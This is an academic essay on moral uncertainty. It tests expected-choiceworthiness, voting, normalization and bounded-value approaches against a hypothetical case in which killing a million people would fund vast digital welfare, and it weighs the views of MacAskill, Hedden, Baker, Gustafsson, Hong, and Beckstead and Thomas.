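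Hedden argues that even total and average utilitarianism, two closely related theories, seem impossible to compare. In Hedden's example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If a unit of total welfare equals a unit of average welfare, MEC recommends the policy unless the decision-maker is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. A different exchange rate only changes how large the population increase must be before the total view determines MEC's recommendation, as in Greaves and Ord's cases, so Hedden concludes that no choice of unit solves the problem.

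MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show at most that some theories are incomparable. People often compare moral views without difficulty. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from large corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. This is a good reply to the claim that comparison is never possible, but it gives little reason to think the theories in the seizure case are comparable. Laura's two views differ about one kind of act, while the welfare theory and the rights theory disagree about what makes any act wrong.

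If the sceptics are right, the swamping argument cannot be stated, because it relies on the claim that more is at stake on the welfare theory than on the rights theory, and that claim is neither true nor false without a shared unit. MEC fails for the same reason. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule only for theories whose stakes can be measured and compared, and say that expected choiceworthiness is otherwise undefined. So a defender of constraints who relies on scepticism can no longer appeal to MEC in the cases where it protected a constraint, such as the case of the lie.

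Scepticism removes an argument for Seize but does not provide one for Respect. Gracely thinks we should follow the most probable theory. That rule protects the million people as long as the rights theory is the most probable. On Hedden's view, what the decision-maker ought to do depends on which theory is true, so her 99% confidence in the rights theory does not protect the million people if that theory is false.

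A more moderate sceptic could accept comparisons between theories of the same kind but reject comparisons between welfare and rights. The total view could then still outweigh other views about population, as Greaves and Ord argue, but the argument for Seize would fail.

### Theories that only rank options

Some rights theories may rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another, which would leave no stakes to compare. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask, even roughly, whether the first gap is larger than the second. If the rights theory only ranks acts, the figure of 1,000 lives per killing has no basis in the theory, whatever the value of r.

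For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method, the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

They illustrate it with a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects deadly riots if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

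| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (credence 35%) | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality (34%) | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontological theory (31%) | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Conviction is the best option according to the most probable theory but the worst according to the other two. Under the Borda rule, a retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so the judge should order a retrial.

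In the seizure case, Seize scores 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 and Respect scores 0.98. These scores don't depend on the size of the gain, so Respect would win by the same margin even if the digital minds' lives were worth a trillion times as much. With only two options, the Borda rule always follows the theory with more than half of the credence. It therefore protects the million people however large the gain, but only while the rights theory is the more probable one.

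However, the Borda rule's recommendation depends on which options are listed. Suppose the decision-maker notices 99 other ways to carry out the seizure, which kill one extra person, two extra people and so on up to 99, for no benefit. Both theories rank all of these below Seize, but the welfare theory ranks them far above Respect, while the rights theory ranks Respect first. Seize now scores (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 98) = 98.02, and Respect scores (0.01 × −100) + (0.99 × 100) = 98. The rule therefore recommends Seize because of 99 options that are worse than Seize on both theories.

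MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which splitting "flick the switch" into "flick it left" and "flick it right" changes the best option in a trolley case. They solve it by giving each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1, and awarding points by the total size of the options ranked above and below it. Splitting an option then splits its size. If the 99 crueller seizures share a size of one half with the original, Respect wins again. Seize wins only if the crueller versions have a combined size above 0.98. But somebody has to assign the sizes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing a related method, expresses doubt that there is any principled way to do it.

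The Borda rule also ignores the size of gains, which the welfare theory does measure, so a gain of one life gets the same points as a gain of a trillion. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use it only for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. To combine these theories with ones that do measure such differences, they tentatively propose rescaling the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread.

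### Asking what the decision-maker would want

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that MEC's difficulties come from taking its numbers from moral theories, whereas decision theory usually takes them from what a person wants. He proposes that, for each theory, a decision-maker should ask how much she would desire an option on the supposition that the theory was true. The strength of that desire replaces choiceworthiness in MEC's formula, which otherwise stays the same. Her desires can reflect morality, self-interest and anything else she cares about.

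This proposal doesn't need an exchange rate between theories, because all the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires. It also works for theories that don't use numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying and don't include a measure of how bad it is, but someone can still ask how much she would want to avoid lying if the commandments were binding.

The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating options, and that we cannot compare desires across standpoints. Makins replies that we have no trouble comparing beliefs across suppositions. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, supposing it rains in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, supposing a positive test.

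In the seizure case, the decision-maker has to compare how much she would want to seize the resources if total utilitarianism were true with how much she would want to leave them alone if the rights theory were true. With 1% credence in total utilitarianism and 99% in the rights theory, she should choose Seize only if the first desire is more than 99 times as strong as the second. The ratio between the stakes was 1,000 in the original figures. But few people would want anything 99 times as much as they would want not to murder a million people, even if they became convinced that total utilitarianism was true.

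Makins accepts that swamping can still happen to someone whose desires are extreme enough. He thinks this is much less troubling, because it affects only some people and it is not clear why they should not act on their desires. He argues that his view is compatible with the claim that anyone who judges a theory true must be motivated to follow it, because a moral judgment could always provide some motivation without providing as much as the theory says is at stake.

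So under the proposal, whether swamping occurs depends on the decision-maker's desires. If the stakes are comparable across theories and she wants each outcome exactly as much as morality would require on each theory, her desires reproduce the original stakes and she should choose Seize. She avoids this only because she would care too little about a trillion happy lives if they really did matter that much. But if she stood to profit from the digital minds and would care little about people's rights even if the rights theory were true, she could also choose Seize without being irrational in Makins's sense, though he allows that she would still be open to moral criticism.

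## Rescaling theories so that each has an equal say

Makins avoids the exchange rate between theories, but a decision-maker could instead set one by rule. In this approach, which philosophers call normalization, she rescales the theories so that none can determine her choices just because its numbers are large, and then applies MEC to the rescaled numbers.

Rescaling is based on the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what a person does. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, motivate the principle with total and average utilitarianism. If someone assumes that the two theories agree about worlds containing one person, the total view swamps the average view in a world of billions, as in Hedden's example. If she assumes instead that they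 agree about worlds containing 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost all of her choices. The two cases differ only in the population size at which she assumes the theories agree.

Unequal influence can also favour a constraint. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life counts the same on both views, MEC implies that she should not lie even to save billions of people.

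An obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so a theory on which little is at stake should have small numbers. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories whose stakes can be compared. They reply that when theories cannot be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so giving them equal say does not misrepresent their stakes. A bolder use of the principle would apply it to comparable theories too. Just as a society might scale down a utility monster's preferences before adding up everyone's, a person might scale down a theory whose stakes are always enormous. This would directly answer the seizure case, but the decision-maker would have to disregard stakes that she believes are real.

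### Three rules

Ted Lockhart's rule, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, equalizes the range. Each option's new score is

(CW(A) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where CW(A) is the option's choiceworthiness on the theory, and the other terms are the theory's lowest and highest values. The best option then scores 1 on every theory and the worst scores 0.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalize the variance. The new score is

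(CW(A) − μ) / σ

where μ is the theory's mean choiceworthiness and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is σ², so theories with the same standard deviation also have the same variance.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, gives each theory the same total, s, to distribute over the options:

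s × CW(A) / (sum of CW over all options)

This resembles an election in which every voter has the same number of votes and may spread them over the candidates. Leicht argues that the rule gives theories an equal say while still reflecting differences in their stakes. In Leicht's example, someone can create either a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each or a world of a hundred people with 101 each. With s set to 100, the total view gives the larger world 99.99 and the smaller one 0.01, while the average view gives them 49.75 and 50.25. The total view therefore prevails once the person's credence in it exceeds about 0.5%.

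However, this result depends on where each scale starts. If the average view's scale started at 100 units instead of zero, its scores would be 0 and 100, and the total view would need about half the credence to win. The seizure case has the same problem. Suppose the welfare theory's scale includes 100 trillion lives elsewhere that will go well whatever the decision-maker does. Its scores for Seize and Respect are then 50.25 and 49.75. If the rights theory's scale starts at its worst option, Seize wins only when credence in the welfare theory exceeds 99.5%. The outcome would then depend largely on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Leicht assumes that most theories have a natural zero, but MEC needs only the differences in value between options.

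### Why variance rather than range

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize, for example, the distance from the mean to the best option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that some choices give theories a more equal say than others. Suppose that on one theory a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good, and that a second theory is its mirror image, with a few wonderful options. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the best option would give these two theories very different amounts of influence, while equalizing the range or the variance would treat them alike.

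The main case against equal range involves someone with 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that caps value at ten billion happy lives and disvalue at ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory sorts options into permitted and forbidden, with little difference within each group, so the difference between lying and not lying takes up its whole range. The utilitarian range, taken over all possible options, runs from one limit to the other, so saving a family of four covers four parts in 20 billion of it. Under equal range, she should therefore not lie unless her credence in the absolutist theory is below one in five billion.

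Equal variance does better, because a theory that splits its options between two extremes has a large standard deviation relative to its range, but it may not do well enough. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, which puts the two groups two standard deviations apart, and the utilitarian standard deviation is 1,000 lives. Saving four people is then worth 0.004 standard deviations, and she may lie only if her credence in the absolutist theory is below about 0.2%. At 1%, she should still let her family die under equal variance. The case is therefore a good reason to reject equal range but a weaker reason to adopt equal variance.

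MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two formal arguments. One starts from the fact that a theory that rates all options equally has no influence, and measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. If a theory scores two options −4 and 1, the nearest theory with equal scores gives both −1.5. If the scores are treated as coordinates, the straight-line distance between the two theories is proportional to the standard deviation of the original theory's scores. The argument's weakness is that distance can be measured in other ways. If it is measured as the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equalizing range instead.

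The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. If a theory gains a tiny amount of credence, and we don't know how the rest is divided, the chance that this changes the choice from option B to option A is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If the choice does change, the improvement is the same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Someone who ignored the size of the improvement and counted only the chance of changing the choice would equalize the average gap instead of the variance.

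MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. The case is reasonable but modest, since each argument would support a different rule if its assumptions changed slightly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by another collaborator, says the search for a principled rule in a sense failed, because no rule was clearly best.

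### Two options, then three

When Seize and Respect are the only options, equal range and equal variance rank them the same way. Under equal range, Seize scores 1 and Respect scores 0 on the welfare theory, and the scores are reversed on the rights theory. With 1% credence in the welfare theory, Seize totals 0.01 and Respect totals 0.99. Under equal variance, the scores are 1 and −1 and the totals are −0.98 and 0.98, the same as under the Borda rule. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equal range and equal variance always agree when there are two options. The fixed-sum rule also agrees with them here if each theory's scale starts at its worst option.

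The size of the trillion-life gain no longer affects the result, so the million people are safe at 99% credence in the rights theory and would be even at 51%. At 49%, Seize wins by 0.51 to 0.49, and it would win by the same margin if the digital minds' welfare exceeded the loss by a single life. Without rescaling, MEC would protect the people at 49% credence unless the gain was above about 960 million lives. Rescaling therefore strengthens the constraint against huge gains and weakens it against modest ones.

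A third option, Replace, would kill 200 million people and use their resources to create just enough digital welfare to make up for the loss. Replace is exactly as good as Respect on the welfare theory and 200 times as wrong as Seize on the rights theory, and neither theory ranks it first.

| | Welfare theory | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | +10¹² | −10⁹ |
| Respect | 0 | 0 |
| Replace | 0 | −2 × 10¹¹ |

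On the welfare theory, the mean is about 3.33 × 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is

√[((6.67 × 10¹¹)² + 2 × (3.33 × 10¹¹)²) / 3] ≈ 4.71 × 10¹¹

Seize is therefore better than Respect by 10¹² / (4.71 × 10¹¹), or 2.12 standard deviations.

On the rights theory, the mean is −6.7 × 10¹⁰. Seize lies 6.6 × 10¹⁰ above it, Respect 6.7 × 10¹⁰ above it and Replace 13.3 × 10¹⁰ below it, so the standard deviation is

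√[((6.6 × 10¹⁰)² + (6.7 × 10¹⁰)² + (13.3 × 10¹⁰)²) / 3] ≈ 9.40 × 10¹⁰

Respect is therefore better than Seize by only 10⁹ / (9.40 × 10¹⁰), or 0.0106 standard deviations.

At 1% credence in the welfare theory, the case for Seize is 0.01 × 2.12 = 0.0212, about twice the case against it, which is 0.99 × 0.0106 = 0.0105. The break-even credence is 0.0106 / (2.12 + 0.0106), or about 0.5%. The other rescaling rules do no better at preventing the welfare theory from prevailing at low credence.

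| Rule | Break-even credence in the welfare theory, two options | With Replace as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 50% | 0.50% |
| Equal variance | 50% | 0.50% |
| Fixed sum, worst option at zero | 50% | 0.25% |

The rights theory rates Replace as so wrong that including it stretches the theory's scale, and rescaling then shrinks the difference between Seize and Respect almost to nothing. At 1% credence in the welfare theory, any third option has the same effect if the rights theory rates it more than about a hundred times as wrong as Seize and the welfare theory rates it equal to Respect.

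Adding a different option has the opposite effect. Suppose the decision-maker could leave the million people alone and also cancel an unrelated project that would have created 200 trillion happy lives. A rights theory that permits leaving lives uncreated would rate this option equal to Respect, while the welfare theory would rate it as a loss 200 times as large as the gain from Seize. With this third option, Respect wins unless credence in the welfare theory exceeds about 99.5%. Whoever lists the options could therefore determine what happens to the million people by adding an option that nobody would choose.

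A better formula would not remove the problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every normalization depends on irrelevant alternatives if it respects unanimous agreement among theories and does not let one theory determine every choice.

### Which options to count

One response is to weight the options, as MacAskill and colleagues do to stop the Borda rule from depending on how finely someone divides them. If Replace has a weight below about 6.5% and the other two options share the rest equally, Respect wins again at 1% credence in the welfare theory. But a worse option would need a smaller weight. If Replace killed all eight billion people, its weight would have to be below about 0.004%. Gustafsson adds that weights deal with splitting one option into two, but not with adding a new option equal in value to an old one. The new option has its own weight, which can change the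 variance and therefore the choice.

A more thorough response is to rescale each theory once, over all possible options, and use that scale for every decision. Among proponents of equal variance, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour this, while MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale over only the options at hand, because nobody can tell where an option stands among all possible options.

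Rescaling theories using only the options at hand leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. When she faces only two of these options, under equal variance she should choose the one that more of her credence favours. So she should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

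Gustafsson describes a more serious failure. A person divides her credence equally between two theories and expects news that will raise one or the other to 60%. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the more probable theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. With only two options, equal variance selects the one that is better on the more probable theory, so she will take the first.

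Before the news arrives, there is a 60% chance that it will favour the true theory, whichever that is, so this plan's expected value on either theory is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Always taking the other option would be worth 4. By following equal variance, she therefore commits to a plan that she knows is worse on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that inconsistent choices make a person exploitable, and they note that the rescaled numbers were never meant to show how theories really compare. This answers the complaint that the exchange rate between theories changes from one decision to the next, but it is a much weaker answer to Gustafsson's case, which does not compare the theories.

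Rescaling over all possible options avoids these inconsistencies but has other problems. Total utilitarianism has no best possible option, since one can always add another happy life, so it has no range to equalize. Its variance may still be finite, but only if options lose weight quickly enough as their values become more extreme. If the weight falls to a quarter each time the value doubles, every doubling adds the same amount to the average squared value, so the variance is infinite.

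Someone also has to choose the weights. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credences she has, before any evidence, about what options there might be, so that the scale stays fixed as she learns more. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on the credences she started with, and he endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies this choice of weights except the need for a variance. The complaint seems right, because two people with the same evidence and the same credences in moral theories could reach opposite verdicts about Seize because their priors differed over options that neither will ever face.

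### Whether equal say hides real stakes

Baker thinks that equal say gives the wrong result even when the scales are well defined. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between the demanding ethics of Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and Dudeism, a self-styled religion modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Baker thinks this person should devote much more time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Equal say gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's ethics. For anyone who disagrees with this judgment, Baker offers an abstract version in which a person gives 50% credence to one act being extremely important and 50% to a rival act being very slightly better.

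If Singer's ethics and Dudeism cannot be compared, the best reply is that Baker's intuition is mistaken, because there is no common scale on which Singer's ethics has more at stake. If they can be compared, MacAskill and colleagues would put both on a common scale before equalizing anything. MEC would then use the true stakes and recommend what Singer's ethics recommends.

The reply protects equal say from Baker's example but makes equal say less useful for fixing swamping. Someone who thinks that saving an existing person matters equally on the welfare theory and the rights theory has already accepted the scale on which MEC recommends Seize. To protect the million people, she would have to rescale theories she already considers comparable, and Baker's objection would then apply in full. The objection would be especially clear for amplified theories, because rescaling each one separately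 erases the only difference between them.

Rescaling over all possible options still allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, as in the case of the lie. This is an advantage over looking only at the options at hand, which makes every disagreement over two options equally important. But rescaling over all possible options does not help with a theory on which nothing matters very much. If even the most important choices are minor on Dudeism, rescaling makes them as important as life and death are on Singer's ethics.

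Leicht's rule allows some difference in stakes within a single decision but caps it, because no gap between two options can exceed the fixed sum. Leicht accepts that theories with very high stakes will have limited influence, and suggests that a person might give consequentialism more credence in large-scale decisions than in everyday ones. But credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, which does not depend on the size of the decision.

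### What protection the million people have

If the decision-maker rescales over the options at hand, the million people's safety does not depend on how much the digital minds would gain. The people are safe as long as she gives the rights theory more than half her credence and has no third option like Replace. If she rescales over all possible options, their safety no longer depends on which options are at hand, but it again depends on the size of the gain.

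Rescaling once over all possible options only fixes the exchange rate between the theories. One standard deviation on the rights theory equals one on the welfare theory, so a unit on the rights theory is worth σ(welfare) / σ(rights) units on the welfare theory. In the seizure case, Respect wins at 1% credence only if this rate is above about 10.1. The rate might well be that high, because total utilitarianism counts every life that an option could create. But the rights theory gives a killing 1,000 times the weight of a life not saved, so if many possible options involve mass killing, the rate could be far below 10.1. Whatever the rate is, Seize will win if its welfare gain is large enough. If Seize produced a thousand times as much welfare, the rate would have to be above about 10,100 for Respect to win.

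Equal variance ensures that such gains have little weight among all possible options. Suppose killing a million people is at least one standard deviation worse than Respect on the rights theory. At 1% credence in the welfare theory, Seize must then be more than 99 standard deviations better than Respect on the welfare theory for MEC to recommend it, so at least one of the two options must lie more than 49.5 standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, options that far out have a combined weight of at most 1/49.5², or about 0.04%. But the weights reflect what the decision-maker expected before she had any evidence. If super-beneficiaries become possible, she may face such an option even if it once seemed very unlikely, and MEC would then recommend Seize.

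## Putting a ceiling on the value of welfare

Even after rescaling over all possible options, a large enough gain in welfare overrides moral constraints. A ceiling would prevent this directly. It could be part of the moral theory, so that extra welfare eventually stops making an option more choiceworthy. It could also be part of the decision-maker's attitude to risk. She can then accept that saving a trillion lives is a trillion times as choiceworthy as saving one, but still cap how much any amount of choiceworthiness counts in her calculation.

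### A ceiling inside the welfare theory

A theory is bounded if choiceworthiness on it cannot rise above or fall below fixed limits. Suppose that on the welfare theory Seize can never be better than Respect by more than b. With credence p in that theory and weight K on the constraint, MEC recommends Respect, however much the digital minds gain, if

pb < (1 − p)K

In the seizure case, K is 10⁹, so b must be below 9.9 × 10¹⁰ at 1% credence in the welfare theory and below 10⁹ at 50%.

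These are low ceilings. The first amounts to 99 billion lives, which humanity would reach in about 1,400 years at the seven billion lives per century that Greaves and Ord assume. If the same ceiling applied to humanity's future, surviving for a million years would be no better on this theory than surviving for 1,400. A ceiling meant only to stop Pascal's Mugging could be far higher. If it were 10²⁰ lives, a one-in-10³⁰ chance of any benefit would be worth less than a billionth of a life, so nobody would have to hand over a wallet. But MEC would still recommend Seize, because its gain of 10¹² would be far below that ceiling.

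A fixed ceiling also protects large groups better than small ones. Without a ceiling, the number of victims makes no difference, because the gain and the weight of the constraint both grow in proportion to it. Suppose b is 9 × 10¹⁰, low enough to save the million people at 1% credence, but the decision-maker may take resources from as few of them as she likes. Each person's resources support a million digital lives, so the resources of 90,000 people reach the ceiling. The case for taking them is 0.01 × 9 × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10⁸, and the case against is 0.99 × 9 × 10⁷, or about 8.9 × 10⁷, so under MEC she should kill the 90,000 and spare the rest. To protect even one person alone at 1% credence, the ceiling would have to be below 99,000 lives, and the constraint would then act much like an absolute one.

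Baker denies that total utilitarianism has any such ceiling, and cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's reason. One can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and each added orphan's well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. An extra dollar does less for someone who already has a million, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why saving C should count for less because one has already saved A and B. A floor on how bad things can get is even harder to believe in than a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

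### The credence left over

Someone could still design a bounded version of utilitarianism, which would rank outcomes by total welfare but let the choiceworthiness of producing them level off as welfare increases. Baker accepts that this theory is coherent, but it is a rival to unbounded utilitarianism, not a replacement. The decision-maker has to divide her credence between the two, and any credence she gives the unbounded theory can be enough for vast welfare stakes to override moral constraints.

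Suppose she moves nine-tenths of her 1% credence to a version with a ceiling of 10¹⁰. That version adds only 0.009 × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10⁷ to the case for Seize. The unbounded version, with the remaining 0.1%, adds 0.001 × 10¹² = 10⁹, which is more than the 9.9 × 10⁸ in favor of Respect. MEC would recommend Respect only if she lowered her credence in the unbounded version to below about 0.09%. If the gain from Seize were a thousand times larger, she would have to lower it to below one in a million. I can't be 99.9999% sure that Monton is wrong about the orphans, and it is hard to see how she could be that sure.

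Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that if a person handles doubt about values by maximizing expected utility, any credence in a view that favours tiny chances of enormous gains commits her to favouring them too.

Baker considers an argument that would rule out every unbounded theory. Perhaps a moral theory, in assigning choiceworthiness, describes the preferences that it would be fitting for a person to have. If rational preferences must be bounded, as some decision theorists hold, then no credible moral theory is unbounded. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each additional happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk when pursuing happy days. Someone who does both has unbounded preferences. This makes it unreasonable to be certain that the decision theorists are right, even though it does not refute them, and anything short of certainty leaves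 some credence in unbounded theories.

### Group prioritarianism

The philosopher Frank Hong designed group prioritarianism, a theory of value on which only welfare matters but it would still be worse to replace humanity with super-beneficiaries. Hong allows that there may be other reasons against replacement, such as rights, but he wants people who care only about welfare to have a reason to oppose it too.

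Ordinary prioritarianism does not supply it. A newly created mind adds value of its own, so replacing one happy human with ten happier minds is an improvement even on that view. Hong applies the extra weight for the worse off to groups instead of individuals:

O = g(W₁) + g(W₂)

Here O is the overall value of a population, W₁ is the total welfare of humans, W₂ is the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Once the super-beneficiaries have enough welfare, giving humans a little more adds more value than giving the super-beneficiaries a lot more.

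Humans' share depends almost entirely on g. Suppose super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources, or about 0.01% if super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient. If g is the logarithm, the best division gives each group half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are, because multiplying their welfare by a fixed factor only adds a constant to the total.

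Neither function has a ceiling, so group prioritarianism slows the growth of the welfare stakes without capping them. It also protects humanity better than it protects particular humans. Suppose there are eight billion humans, and existing super-beneficiaries have as much welfare as 10¹⁵ human lives. Taking the million people's resources would kill them but leave the rest of humanity alive. It would add 10¹² to the super-beneficiaries' welfare and subtract 10⁶ from humanity's. With the square root, the gain in value is about 15,800 and the loss about 5.6. With the logarithm, the gain is still eight times the loss.

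Hong's theory gives a different answer if no super-beneficiaries exist yet, as in the seizure case. Hong holds that populations containing different groups cannot be compared, so creating the first super-beneficiaries makes the world neither better nor worse. Seize and Respect are therefore incomparable, and the theory provides no number to use in MEC. Without this principle, one could improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people, because this would split one group into two, and the two smaller groups would together count for more than the original one when g flattens out.

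Hong acknowledges the unwelcome result that, on this principle, creating a new group through oppression does not make the world worse either. The theory also needs an account of which groups count. If each person is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism again, and if everyone belongs to one group, it favours replacement again. Hong suggests looking for divisions that help explain large differences in welfare, and testing them against our judgments about redistribution. In a further case, a few royals are fabulously well off and an enormous population has lives barely worth living. If the second group's total welfare is large enough, it can be better, on this theory, to create one more royal with a mediocre life than to double the welfare of everyone in the second group. Hong is willing to accept some results of this kind for the sake of human survival. Anyone who finds them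 harder to accept will keep some credence in total utilitarianism, with the consequences already described.

### A ceiling on the decision-maker's utility

The second proposal leaves every moral theory unchanged. The decision-maker converts choiceworthiness into utility, a measure that also reflects her attitude to risk, and maximizes expected utility instead of expected choiceworthiness. If utility has upper and lower limits, she can keep as much credence in unbounded theories as she likes, because no theory can contribute more than the limit.

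Baker illustrates this with the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where x is choiceworthiness and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. Near zero, U(x) is almost equal to x. As x grows, U(x) levels off towards 100, and as x falls, it levels off towards −100. In Baker's example, a person has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory and 0.001% in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected total |
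|---|---|---|---|
| First act, choiceworthiness | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Second act, choiceworthiness | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| First act, utility | 9.97 | 5 | 9.97 |
| Second act, utility | 5 | 100 | 5 |

MEC recommends the second act because of a one-in-100,000 chance that it is worth a million. Once the function reduces that million to 100, MEC recommends the first act by a wide margin.

Baker thinks this is a plausible response to fanaticism but describes a case in which it gives the wrong answer. A person has 49% credence in a theory on which one act is better by 100,000, and 51% credence in a theory on which the other act is better by 10,000. She should apparently choose the first act, because the stakes differ tenfold and the credences hardly differ. But both figures are so large that the function turns each into 100, so the second act wins by 51 to 49. Raising the function's limits would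 fix this case, but the same problem would arise in a similar case with larger numbers.

The numbers in the seizure case are far larger than these. With Baker's function, the gain of 10¹² becomes 100 and the million killings become −100, so at 1% credence in the welfare theory Seize scores 1 − 99 = −98 and Respect scores 0. But a single killing, valued at −1,000, also becomes −100 to within a millionth, so the function hardly distinguishes killing one person from killing a million. The decision-maker needs higher limits to tell them apart. If she replaces both 100s in the formula with L, Respect scores higher than Seize at 1% credence as long as L is below about 9.9 × 10¹⁰, nearly the same figure as for a ceiling inside the theory. At 10% credence, L must be below about 9 × 10⁹. At more than 50%, Seize scores higher whatever the value of L.

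A person can be cautious about risk without putting a limit on utility. In Lara Buchak's theory, which Baker discusses, a cautious person shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst result, for example by squaring it. Seize is then worth its worst result plus the shrunken chance of the improvement, which is −10⁹ + 0.01² × (10¹² + 10⁹), or about −9 × 10⁸. This protects the people only until the gain reaches about 10¹³. Squaring a positive probability never makes it zero, so a large enough gain still outweighs the worst result.

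### Large gains for small risks

Beckstead and Thomas argue that any ceiling has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with probability less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

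The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with some good outcome for certain.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. There is then a better prospect with a slightly lower probability and a larger payoff.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as small as you like.
4. Assume that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last prospect is then better than the first.

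The conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is that for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Anyone who wants to avoid it must give up transitivity or reject step 2, and they call rejecting step 2 timidity. A person who ranks prospects by expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. The same is true of utility if she ranks them by expected utility. A ceiling on either value or utility is therefore a form of timidity.

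An example from Beckstead and Thomas makes timidity look worse. A timid theory might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. In the example, a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone redesigns it so that success usually saves 10,000 people, but 1% of successes save only 999. This is surely an improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

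A ceiling also makes the value of an act depend on distant events that the act cannot affect. If the universe already contains enough happy lives to bring total value close to the limit, creating another trillion adds almost nothing, so the decision-maker would not kill the million people. If the universe is otherwise empty, Seize might add far more value. She would therefore need to know about life in remote galaxies before deciding whether to kill them. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial because things once went well somewhere far away.

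Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a modest further assumption, a reckless person must prefer some gambles to each of their possible outcomes. Whatever she won, she would rather trade it for another chance at the same gamble. They don't claim to have found an acceptable solution.

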